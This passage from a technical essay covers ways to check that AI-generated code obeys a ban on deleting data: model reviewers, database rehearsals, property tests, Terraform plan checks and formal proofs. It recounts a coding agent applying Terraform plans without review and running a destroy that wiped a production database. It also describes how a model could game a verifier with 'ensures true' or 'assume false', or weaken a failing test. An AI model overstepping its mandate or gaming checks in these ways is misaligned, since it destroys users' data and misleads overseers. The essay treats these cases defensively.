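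Both studies differ from the shop's situation in how much the reviewer has to examine. A HumanEval task describes what one short function should compute, and the prompt contains everything the reviewer needs. To confirm that a change obeys a prohibition, a reviewer has to establish that the prohibited behavior occurs nowhere, including in files the change doesn't mention. The low miss rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would miss the cascade.

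### Newer models and larger projects

More recent models still do badly at judging realistic work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built a benchmark from the histories of 140 Python projects and tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. Separately, they had models judge finished implementations without knowing who had written them. These reviewers, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

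Results are much better for planted defects. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested eight models as reviewers of scientific code. They caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 clean changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most clean changes. In all 113 false alarms from the three GPT models, the reasons for rejection included inadequate tests. A team that asked about one constraint at a time could ignore such complaints.

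The contrast suggests that success at catching planted defects is weak evidence of success at catching the mistakes agents make. A planted defect is a deliberate change to working code, whereas an agent's own mistake has usually survived the agent's tests. The studies also differ in models, prompts and kinds of code, so the contrast can't show how much each factor contributes.

Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents repaired between a quarter and a half of their mistakes when a message named the failing test, compared with between a tenth and a third when it said only that verification had failed. This is a practical reason to send the agent the recorded line along with the verdict.

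#### Written decisions in real repositories

Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, come closer to checking a project's own rules. They extracted 1,317 accepted decisions from architectural decision records in 109 repositories. These records are short documents in which a team writes down a design choice and the reasons for it. For each decision, a program retrieved the five most similar pieces of code, and four small open models judged whether the code complied, didn't comply or didn't contain enough information to tell.

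On a sample of 305 decisions, the models were right in 83% to 91% of cases and found 77% to 92% of the instances of non-compliance. They had more trouble recognising when the code didn't contain enough information to judge compliance. Three of the four recognised only 64% to 69% of these cases. Llama 3.1 recognised 92%, but it also judged the code insufficient in many cases where it was sufficient. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment made up 42% of the misjudged cases. The shop's rule depends on facts of this kind, such as the structure and settings of the live database.

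The scores may be too favourable, because the people who determined the right answers did so while checking the models' answers. The study also doesn't test prohibitions. The models were instructed to report non-compliance if no code showed any trace of the decision. That makes sense for "use this library", but a project that obeys "never delete orders" contains no trace of that decision, so a reviewer following the instructions would report a violation in every project that obeyed the ban.

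None of these studies measures how often a model notices that a change breaks a ban on destroying data. A team can measure this by giving the reviewing model the nightly job, the repaired version and some harmless changes, each with and without the migration.

### A model reviewing a model's work

A common objection to model review is that the reviewer may miss the same errors as the writer. If a model overlooks cascades when it writes a deletion, it may also overlook them when it reviews one. Models from different developers may share weaknesses too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

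Song's experiment used 30 texts and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In one comparison, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas two sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64. Adding a different model therefore helped more than adding a second session of the same one.

This doesn't make the two models independent. If their chances of finding an error had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 errors together:

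56 + 64 − (56 × 64 / 150) ≈ 96

The shortfall means that they tended to find and miss the same errors, perhaps because some errors were harder to find. The benefit may also have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its difference from Claude, since pairing the two was not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice. Song matched findings to errors with a program and didn't check the matches by hand. Only a third of the material was code.

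There is also evidence that a model can correct its own work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version.

| Writer | No review | Review by Claude | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
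| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably, so it could recognize at least some of its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as its difference from the writer. The reviewers could also rewrite the code. A reviewer that checks constraints should only report problems, so that a false alarm wastes some time but doesn't break a working change.

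Language models' favouritism towards their own writing appears to be minor for code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found only one clear case, in which Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's, and the preference disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style. More generally, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes on average 89.6% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference weakened under various controls but never disappeared, even though the judges marked one criterion at a time. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes work in which models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but did harm where those answers were wrong, which is where a review is needed.

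For the nightly job, the information reviewers receive will probably matter more than which models they are. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a study of 2,880 scenarios that varied the evidence and the models separately. Different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. The estimated effect was 40.9 percentage points for the sources and 11.3 for using different models. If five different models see only the diff, none of them will see the migration, so their agreement will be no evidence about the cascade.

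### What people do better

People have difficulty with the same kind of violation. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) includes a study that concluded that defects are hard to find when the necessary information is spread throughout the software. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), understanding a change that is large or covers many files often exceeds a reviewer's working memory, and fatigue and unfamiliar code make reviews worse. These findings support keeping changes small and giving reviewers a written list of places so they don't have to remember them. The findings don't show how often people would catch the cascade, but an experienced developer who had only the diff could easily miss it.

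Models can outperform people at finding ordinary bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* summarises a 2024 study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a model did so less often than the model alone, which favours having a person check the model's findings. That person has to check the model's reasons as well as its verdicts. When the models in Jin and Chen's 2026 study correctly rejected faulty code, they described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of cases but identified the type of fault in only 38% to 75%.

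Model review is cheap. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, adding Claude's review to GPT-5.5's work cost about $0.25 and took about 74 seconds per problem, though a review that has to read a large repository would cost more. Developers also have to spend time investigating each false alarm. Of the shop's 200 changes a month, 195 don't touch customer or order records, and a model with a false alarm rate of 25% would wrongly flag about 49 of those.

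The shop can avoid most of that work by using a model for checks where a wrong answer is easy to correct. Visual Studio Code's rule against misusing another component's storage keys is a good one for a model to check, because the evidence is in the code and a missed violation does little lasting damage.

For the five changes that touch customer or order records, a model can list the places and the evidence for each, and a person should give the verdict. People have time for five reviews a month, and only people know some of the answers. For example, the repository doesn't show whether the accountants need the notes on a six-year-old order, so a model or developer should answer "cannot tell" until somebody has asked the accountants.

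## Running the change on a copy of the data

A reviewer who answers "cannot tell" about a trigger or a cascade can often settle the question by running the change on a copy of the data and comparing the copy before and after. The comparison reveals any missing order, whether a cascade, a trigger or a stored function removed it, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out beforehand how orders might disappear.

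A rehearsal of the nightly job has six steps:

1. Restore a recent copy of the production database, including its foreign keys, triggers and stored functions.
2. Cut the copy's connections to live systems.
3. Record the contents of the protected tables.
4. Run the job with the database role and settings it will have in production.
5. Compare the protected tables with the record.
6. Discard the copy.

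The copy needs the constraints between tables as well as the rows. If somebody copies the rows of `customers` and `orders` into new tables without the foreign key, the job deletes the customers but leaves their orders, and the trial run doesn't reveal the violation. Restoring a full backup avoids this and also tests the backup.

The second step, cutting the connections, protects the shop from the rehearsal. In the Supabase incident, the supposedly disposable database was the production database. Rehearsing on a machine with no network route to production is safest, because a wrong address then causes only an error. Cutting the connections also keeps the job from emailing real customers.

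For the third step, one statement is enough:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders_before AS SELECT * FROM orders;
```

The new table has no foreign keys, so the cascade can't reach it.

abrandl (2021), in *Database Testing*, describes how GitLab, a company that hosts code repositories, set out to rehearse changes to its own database. GitLab keeps a replica, a second database that follows production closely but serves no users. A tool called Database Lab makes a full, writable clone of the replica in seconds. An automated process runs the proposed migration on the clone, posts the results for the developer and destroys the clone. Before that, GitLab had relied on a staging database less than 5% the size of production, and migrations often succeeded there and then failed on the live site.

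According to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*, the report now lists every query with the number of rows it changed, and developers can't merge a migration until the test succeeds. But the test succeeds when its jobs finish, so the shop would have to add its own comparison as a job that can fail. The row counts can't replace that comparison, because PostgreSQL's count for `DELETE FROM customers` leaves out the orders that the cascade removes.

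### Comparing counts, keys and values

Clause C4 requires every order that was present before the rehearsal to be present and unchanged afterwards. The copy has 1,000,000 orders before the job and 999,412 after it, so the job fails. This query names the 588 lost keys:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders_before
EXCEPT
SELECT id FROM orders;
```

The keys are more useful to the developer than the verdict. The developer can look up a few of them in `orders_before`, see that the orders belong to customers the job deleted, and trace the problem to the cascade.

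Counting the rows would have been enough in this case. But suppose the model rewrites the job to keep a record for the accounts by inserting an archive row into `orders`, with a new id, for each lost order. The table loses 588 rows and gains 588, so the count doesn't change and only comparing keys reveals the loss.

Comparing keys is too weak for a different kind of change. A job that sets the total of every order to zero leaves every key in place. The query given with C4, which compares whole rows, catches all three changes:

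| Change | Row count | Comparison of keys | Comparison of whole rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly job | Fail (999,412) | Fail (588 missing) | Fail |
| Nightly job with 588 archive rows | Pass (1,000,000) | Fail (588 missing) | Fail |
| Job that sets totals to zero | Pass (1,000,000) | Pass (none missing) | Fail |

If a migration adds a column to `orders`, a whole-row comparison that selects every column returns an error because the two sides no longer have the same columns. Listing the old columns by name avoids this. If the migration has dropped one of those columns, the query still returns an error, and the shop should count that as a failure.

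The comparison also helps with questions that only people can answer. If a change shortens the notes field where staff have recorded tax numbers, the query returns every order whose notes lost text. The accountants can then look at those orders instead of guessing what the change might affect.

### Why a small sample can miss the loss

Copying and comparing a large database takes time and storage, so a team may prefer to rehearse on a sample. Suppose the shop includes each order with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Each affected order then has a 99% chance of being left out, and the chance that the sample contains none of the 588 is:

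0.99^588 ≈ 0.003

A miss is therefore unlikely, at about 0.3%. If the job affected only 20 orders, the chance would be:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The rehearsal would then miss the violation about 82% of the time. Even a 5% sample would miss it about 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 affected orders, the shop would need to sample about 14% of its orders. If only one order were affected, it would need to sample 95% of them.

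These figures assume that the sample picks orders independently, but a realistic sample usually doesn't. The foreign key would reject an order whose customer isn't in the copy, so the natural method is to sample customers and take all their orders. If the 588 affected orders belong to 150 customers, a 1% sample of customers has a 0.99^150, or about 22%, chance of missing all 150, compared with 0.3% for missing the same orders when they are picked independently.

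GitLab tests long-running batched migrations by running a sample of batches, picked evenly across the table's range of ids, for 30 minutes. This is a reasonable way to estimate how long a migration will take, but it would work poorly for C4. Customers who have been inactive for five years have mostly old orders, which probably sit close together at the low end of the id range, so a few batches could easily miss them all.

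The shop could instead copy every customer that the job's `WHERE` selects and all the rows that refer to them. This would reliably catch the fault in the nightly job, but it would miss a change that damages orders outside the selection. The shop has only a million orders, so it should copy and compare the whole table.

### Generating cases that the copy lacks

Even a full copy contains only the situations that have occurred so far. If no inactive customer had any orders on the day of the test run, the job would pass and could still delete orders a month later. Handwritten tests may not catch this problem either. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that a test suite passes if the developer and the model have both missed the same case.

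Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks a stated property on each. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximation of this statement:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In the shop example, x is a small invented database and the date the job runs, and f(x) is the database after the job has run. The precondition, pre(x), is that every order belongs to an existing customer. Nobody can try every possible database, so a generator draws examples, and an oracle, the part of the test that decides pass or fail, checks the property P on each one.

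With Hypothesis, a Python library for these tests, the central part could read:

```python
@given(shops())
def test_cleanup_keeps_orders(shop):
    load(shop)
    before = rows("orders")
    run_cleanup(shop.today)
    assert before <= rows("orders")
```

Here `shops` is the generator, `load` replaces the contents of the test database, and `rows` returns the set of all rows in a table. The last line checks that every earlier row is still in the table. The shop could state three properties for the job:

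- Every order that existed before the job exists afterwards and is unchanged.
- Every customer who was active in the last five years is still there.
- Every inactive customer who has no orders is gone.

The first is C4. The second and third come from the developer's request. The third is needed because a job that does nothing would satisfy the other two.

When a test fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that still fails. For the nightly job, it would probably end with one inactive customer who has one order, which is much easier to understand than 588 keys from a live shop.

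The test can catch the fault only if its generator produces an inactive customer with an order. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. If one invented shop in a thousand contains such a customer, 100 inputs include one of those shops only about 10% of the time. If the generator never gives inactive customers any orders, as in the job's original tests, the test passes every time. The test database also needs the real foreign keys. SQLite, a small database that is popular for testing, doesn't enforce foreign keys unless a program turns enforcement on, so the orders would survive and the test would pass.

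Models can write these tests, though the evidence covers the faults they find better than those they miss. Agentic-PBT is a prompt that directs a coding agent to write property-based tests and report faults. Naziri and colleagues studied it on ten programs, including PostgreSQL, and filed 180 reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. In an earlier evaluation with an older model, the tool's developers sampled 50 reports from a pool that favoured the most convincing ones, and judged 28 to be real.

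Two of Agentic-PBT's instructions would cause trouble for the shop. The agent may test only properties explicitly stated in the code, and nothing in the clean-up job states that it keeps orders. The agent must also revise a test if it judges the failure a false alarm. If it finds `ON DELETE CASCADE` in the old migration, it could conclude that losing the orders is intended and weaken the test. The shop should therefore write the first property itself and let the model write the generator. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, gives a similar reason for supplying the rule. A property can encode a prohibition directly, but models rarely generated some kinds of invariant correctly without a lot of context.

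### Checking a list of planned changes

Some tools can do a dry run, which lists the actions they would take without taking them. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for creating and destroying servers and databases, has a command for this. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the resources it manages, compares that state with the configuration and proposes the actions that would make the two match.

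Terraform can write the plan in a format that other programs can read. Shortened, the entry for a database that it intends to delete would look like this:

```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": { "actions": ["delete"] }
}
```

A checker can compare these entries with a written rule, such as "no plan may delete a database". According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, a replaced resource appears as a deletion and a creation, in either order. A search for `delete` therefore also finds replacements, which matters because a replacement database starts out empty. The format also gives each resource's values before and after the change, so a checker can reject an update that shortens how long backups are kept.

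Open Policy Agent is a tool that evaluates such rules, and its tutorial *Terraform* gives an example that scores a whole plan. Deleting a server adds 10 points and creating one adds 1, while deleting a group of servers adds 100 and creating one adds 10. A plan passes if it scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions. The example assigns no points to databases, so a plan that deleted only a database would score 0 and pass. A team that copied the tutorial without extending its list would miss the most serious loss.

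A plan also does not show every effect of a change. Some values are unknown until Terraform applies the changes. If somebody changes the system after the plan is made, the effect may differ from what the plan listed, so HashiCorp recommends checking the final plan again before applying it. Terraform plans cover resources such as servers and databases, so they would not list the rows that a clean-up job deletes.

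#### What Alexey Grigorev saw and approved

The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's production setup on 26 February 2026 involved two plans, and nobody checked either before Terraform acted. The first was for a new website he was adding to his existing Terraform project. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that he let Claude Code run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` instead of reviewing the plan himself.

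The number of resources in that plan was a clear warning. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that the plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he expected five or six. The missing state file was on his old computer, and HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* confirms that Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration if its state is empty. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was already applying the plan when he noticed the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

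A limit on the total number of changes would have stopped this first plan, but a rule against deletions would not have, because the problem was the number of creations.

Grigorev then told the agent to remove only the new resources. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While the agent deleted duplicates one by one, he fetched an archive of his Terraform files from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform.

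The agent next proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that it would be cleaner for Terraform to remove what it had created. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop the agent. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that this removes everything the configuration manages. By then, the configuration included the production database, the network and the load balancers.

So Grigorev consented to the command, but only as a way to delete duplicates. He does not mention in either account that he read a list of planned deletions before the command ran, and his timeline includes an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform ran it without a confirmation prompt. Both accounts are his own recollections. The wording of the agent's proposal differs between them, but in both, the state file was swapped and he did not stop the command.

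Running `terraform plan -destroy` after the swap would have listed the live database for deletion without deleting anything. A rule against deleting databases would have rejected that plan, and Grigorev would probably have recognised the names in it. A team can save the destroy plan to a file, check it and apply that file, so that Terraform carries out the plan they approved. Grigorev now has the agent generate a plan, reviews it by hand and runs the commands himself.

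He also restores the previous night's backup to a new database every day, which gives him a fresh copy for rehearsals. An automatic check then counts the rows in one table, `email`. This confirms that the backup produces a working database, but the check would pass even if every other table were empty.

### What a rehearsal can't show

A rehearsal covers only code that actually runs. A model might write a job with a branch for the live system:

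```python
if settings.ENVIRONMENT == "production":
    remove_archived_orders()
```

If the copy runs with `ENVIRONMENT` set to `staging`, the rehearsal never reaches the second line. Using the production value lets the rehearsal reach it, but may also make the job contact live services, which is another reason to cut the connections first. Addresses and passwords still have to differ between the copy and production, so a reviewer should list every such difference and read the code that depends on it.

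Effects outside the database don't appear in the comparison. If the clean-up job also asks an invoicing company to delete each customer's account, the company may delete the invoices while every row in `orders` stays the same. With the network cut, the request fails, and the job may stop before its later steps. A stand-in for the service can accept the requests so that the job continues, and record them so that the shop can check them against its constraint. It can't show what the real company would do with the requests.

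The live data also keeps changing after the shop makes the copy. Support staff might merge two accounts on Monday and attach recent orders to an old, inactive customer record, which the job then deletes that night. A rehearsal on Sunday's copy would not include that case. The job also depends on the current date, so each night it selects customers it did not select the night before. The shop can rehearse with several future dates if the job takes the date as a setting, but the copy will still lack any orders placed in the meantime.

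Running the job on a copy also doesn't test how it handles orders that arrive while it is running, because nobody is shopping on the copy. The shop could instead run the job on the live database inside a transaction, make the comparison and then cancel the transaction. This uses current data and needs no copy, but it can block customers' changes while the job runs, and a job that saves its own work partway through would actually delete the orders. With either method, how much confidence a pass deserves depends on how many cases it covered.

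### Protecting the people in the copy

A full copy contains the names, addresses and purchases of real customers, and a rehearsal runs new, possibly faulty code on it. The obvious precaution is to remove the personal details first. GitLab considered this and abandoned it. abrandl gives several reasons:

- Removing one sensitive field at a time may leave combinations that identify a person.
- Somebody has to update the list of sensitive fields whenever the structure of the database changes, and one missed field can expose real people.
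- Removing details changes how the data is distributed and stored, which distorts measurements of speed.

The last reason matters less to the shop because it wants to know whether orders survive, not how long the job takes. C4 can work on a copy with invented names and addresses if the ids, the dates and the links between tables are real. But invented values can change the result. If the shop replaces every email address with an `@example.com` address, a job that identifies test accounts by that ending and deletes them would delete every customer on the copy, causing a false alarm. A different replacement could hide the test accounts and cause a miss.

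GitLab chose to restrict access instead. abrandl's design treats the machine that runs the rehearsal as a production system, with the same monitoring and audits, and blocks its network so that code can't send data out. Only database maintainers can read the full output, and other developers receive a summary.

The shop could use the same arrangement and replace the fields that C4 doesn't need, such as phone numbers. It should delete the copy as soon as the comparison is finished, because the copy would otherwise still hold the records of customers the shop has since erased. The comparison report can also expose customer data, especially if a coding agent reads it to repair the job. A whole-row comparison prints the contents of the affected orders, and an agent that uses an outside model would send them to that model's provider. The agent needs only the row keys and the names of the columns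 that changed.

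## Proving that the code keeps the constraint

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a machine checking the proof. A rehearsal tests the job only on the orders in the copy, and a property-based test adds some invented shops, but a proof can cover every possible shop.

Proving that code keeps a constraint used to take too much work for most software. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), published proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code they cover, so developers have mainly used the method for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. Language models could reduce this work by writing the proofs.

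### From a contract to a formula

A precondition states what must be true when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it ends. Together they form a contract, which textbooks write like this:

{P} C {Q}

If the precondition P holds when the code C starts, the postcondition Q holds when C finishes.

A verifier usually works backwards from Q. For `x > 0` to hold after `x := x + 1`, `x + 1 > 0` must hold before it. Repeating this step for each statement produces a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the code keeps its contract. When the code calls another function, the verifier relies on that function's contract.

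The verifier can't determine how many times a loop will run, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. The verifier checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop ends.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, sends these formulas to a solver. The solver looks for values that make a formula false. If it proves that none exist, the code keeps its contract for every input that meets the precondition. Because of Rice's theorem, the verifier can't succeed on all correct code, and the programmer sometimes has to add hints.

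### The clean-up job with and without the cascade

A frame condition states what a piece of code must leave unchanged. For the shop, every order present before the call must be present after it, with the same contents:

∀o: o ∈ before ⇒ o ∈ after

Here o is a whole row, so an order with a changed total counts as missing. Clause C4 requires the same property of a single rehearsed run, whereas a proof would establish it for all runs.

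This Dafny program models the shop's database and the clean-up job:

```dafny
datatype Order = Order(id: int, customer: int, total: int)

class Shop {
  var customers: set<int>
  var orders: set<Order>

  method {:axiom} DeleteCustomer(c: int)
    modifies this
    ensures customers == old(customers) - {c}
    ensures orders == set o | o in old(orders) && o.customer != c
}

method CleanUp(db: Shop, inactive: seq<int>)
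  modifies db
  ensures old(db.orders) <= db.orders
{
  for i := 0 to |inactive|
    invariant old(db.orders) <= db.orders
  {
    db.DeleteCustomer(inactive[i]);
  }
}
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, `old` refers to the value before the call, and `<=` between sets means "is contained in". The frame condition is the `ensures` line of `CleanUp`. The last line of `DeleteCustomer` describes the cascade, which leaves only the orders of other customers. `DeleteCustomer` has no body, and the word `axiom` makes Dafny accept its contract without proof.

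`CleanUp` has no precondition, so the proof must work for any shop and any list of customers. The invariant holds before the first pass, when nothing has changed, and at the end it is identical to the postcondition. Everything therefore depends on whether one pass preserves it. Let B be the original orders, D the orders before the pass and c the customer to delete. The solver has to decide whether this is always true:

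B ⊆ D ⇒ B ⊆ {o ∈ D : o.customer ≠ c}

If order 4127 belongs to customer 41, deleting customer 41 removes an order that was in B. Dafny therefore reports that it can't prove that the loop maintains the invariant. The deletion is the only statement in the loop, so the error is easy to trace to it.

The job passes if it first checks that the customer has no orders:

```dafny
if forall o :: o in db.orders ==> o.customer != inactive[i] {
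  db.DeleteCustomer(inactive[i]);
}
```

Every order in D now belongs to someone other than c, so the deletion removes none of them. The proof takes the condition into account, unlike clause C1, which rejects this harmless version until the shop changes its foreign key.

Now suppose that whoever wrote the model of the database forgot the cascade, and the last line of `DeleteCustomer` reads:

```dafny
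ensures orders == old(orders)
```

The original job now passes, because in this model deleting a customer never affects an order. The proof is valid, but PostgreSQL still has the cascade, so the shop loses 588 orders when the job runs on the live data.

A proof covers only the model and the specification, not the running system. The abstract of *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* treats whether the host environment "correctly implements its side" of the policy as a separate problem. The shop could reduce the risk of a mismatch between the contract of `DeleteCustomer` and the database by using a program to generate the contract from PostgreSQL's list of foreign keys. It could also test the contract by deleting a few customers from a copy of the database and checking the results against the contract.

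The live job is also two lines of SQL, not a Dafny loop. Dafny can translate verified code into Python, but the proof would not cover the call to the database or any trigger missing from the model.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) addresses a problem much like the shop's. A computer, called the code consumer, receives a program from an untrusted producer and must determine whether it is safe to run. A cryptographic signature can identify the producer, but it doesn't show that the program is safe, because even trusted people make mistakes.

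In Necula's approach, the consumer publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it follows the policy. The consumer computes the verification condition, the formula to be proved, from the program itself, so the producer can't substitute an easier one. A small checker then confirms that the proof establishes this condition. After that, the program can run any number of times without further safety checks.

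Necula demonstrated this with a hand-optimised assembly routine that sums a list of numbers. The policy allowed the routine to read only valid memory locations, and the loop invariant specified the type of the value in each register. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way to the consumer, the check normally fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The consumer has to trust only the checker and the policy.

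This arrangement suits generated code because it assumes nothing about how the producer works. A proof that passes is valid even if the model guessed, misinterpreted the task or needed a hundred attempts. In a companion paper on operating-system kernels, Necula and Lee identified generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty, and models can now do some of that work. A Cambridge lecture by Khachaturov (2026), *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, applies the idea directly. The user provides the specification, the model generates the code and the proof, and the compiler checks them.

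Dafny departs from the original design because its users have to trust a large solver. Lean, a proof assistant in which the user writes out the steps of a proof, is closer to that design because a small kernel checks the finished proof.

The consumer also has to keep control of the specification. A model that is allowed to edit the whole file can replace the frame condition with `ensures true`, which any code satisfies. It can also insert `assume false`, which makes the verifier accept the rest of the function, because anything follows from a contradiction. The shop should keep the database model and the frame condition in a file that the agent can't change, and reject any generated code that adds an assumption.

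### How often models produce a proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues measured how often models can write code and prove that it meets a given specification in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. Nine models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages. The main results cover roughly 6,900 tasks, excluding faulty tasks and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

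The study's best-known figures are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved: 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. The table also gives the best single model's results and those from a harder 2026 benchmark.

| Language | Any of nine models, 2025 | Best single model, 2025 | GPT-5.3 Codex on classical algorithms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 42.9% |
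| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 11.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 11.7% |

Pooling results across models is more defensible here than in most benchmarks, because the verifier identifies which proofs are valid. A team willing to pay for all nine models could therefore get the pooled rate. When five models each write a linter rule, by contrast, somebody still has to find out which one works. Even for proofs, the pooled rate is misleading for a team with only one model.

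The same caution applies to a result on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs that come with a specification and lack only the hints for the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues report 96% for the pooled models, but the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. The record in June 2024 was 68%.

*AxDafny* (2026) has since surpassed that single-model figure with an agent that repeatedly revises its work using the verifier's messages. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved 92.7% of DafnyBench. GPT-5.5 solved 88.9% with the agent but only 54.6% in a single attempt without it, so the feedback accounted for much of its success.

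Models do much worse when the proof has to follow a property through a whole data structure. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages. One is insertion into a red-black tree, a structure that keeps itself balanced. Proving that a single rearrangement preserves the order of the entries is fairly easy, but the full proof must show that the entire tree stays balanced. The last column of the table shows the results. With more rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.7% in Verus, higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks had inflated earlier scores.

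The figures are lower still when a model has to do everything itself, starting from the problem description. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites end-to-end results on 687 Rust programming problems, where Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 1.88% with one attempt each and the best published result was 5.51%, by GPT-5.5.

Researchers have also begun to test whole repositories. *Vero* (2026) counts a Lean repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. An unproven specification may only lack a proof, or the code may violate it. Likewise, if a model proves only that the shop's job keeps active customers, the shop still doesn't know whether the job keeps orders.

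Verifying the clean-up job is much closer to the easy tasks than to verifying a red-black tree, since the job's invariant is one line long. A current model could probably complete the proof. But these benchmarks mostly contain small functions and algorithms, so they don't measure how well a model would describe a live database.

### Deriving the formal rule from a written policy

The shop starts with an English sentence, which somebody has to turn into something like the frame condition. Two systems use a model to attempt this.

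*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written security request. A model writes a Python function that allows or denies an agent's actions, along with the function's preconditions and postconditions. The model asks the user about ambiguities in the request, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. Once the function passes generated tests, the Nagini verifier tries to prove that the postconditions hold whenever the preconditions do. While the agent works, the function checks each action before it happens.

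On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to 0% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 42.1% to 63.3%. On EICU-AC, where an assistant must refuse questions about hospital records that the user's role doesn't cover, VeriGuard made the right decision every time. On a set of rules for web agents, its accuracy was 95.1% to 97.2%, depending on the model.

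These numbers are weak evidence of the proof's value. Just asking a model whether each action followed the policy also cut attack success to 0%, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached 0% before they added formal verification. The proof also doesn't cover the model that reads the agent's output and fills in the function's arguments.

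In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model translates each rule of a policy into a Lean specification, writes a program that checks the rule, and proves that the program and the specification always agree. A person then only has to check that the specification matches the policy.

They tested this on 114 customer-service tasks for a telephone company, using a score that combines completing the task with following the policy. The agent, a small Qwen3 model, scored 32.17% without checks. It scored 83.77% with the automatically proved Lean checks, close to the 87.70% it scored with Python checks that people had validated by hand.

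Most of the improvement, however, came from rules that were not in the policy. Python checks based on the written policy alone raised the score only to 42.11%. It rose to 71.10% when the researchers added rules derived from the agent's failures, and to 87.70% with a check that the agent had done everything the user asked. In one case the policy allowed "at most 2GB" of extra data while the task required exactly 2GB, so even a flawless translation of the policy would have enforced the wrong rule.

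### Errors in the specification

The central objection to these methods is that somebody must still confirm that the formal rule means the same as the written one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) says that having a model write the specification "only relocates the trust problem". Miculicich and colleagues concede that their guarantee depends on a user validating the generated constraints.

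A faulty specification is hard to notice because it makes the proof succeed. Each of these would let through code that loses orders:

| Faulty specification | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| The number of orders doesn't fall | A job that replaces lost orders with archive rows |
| The job keeps the orders of all remaining customers | The nightly job |
| Precondition: no inactive customer has orders | The nightly job |
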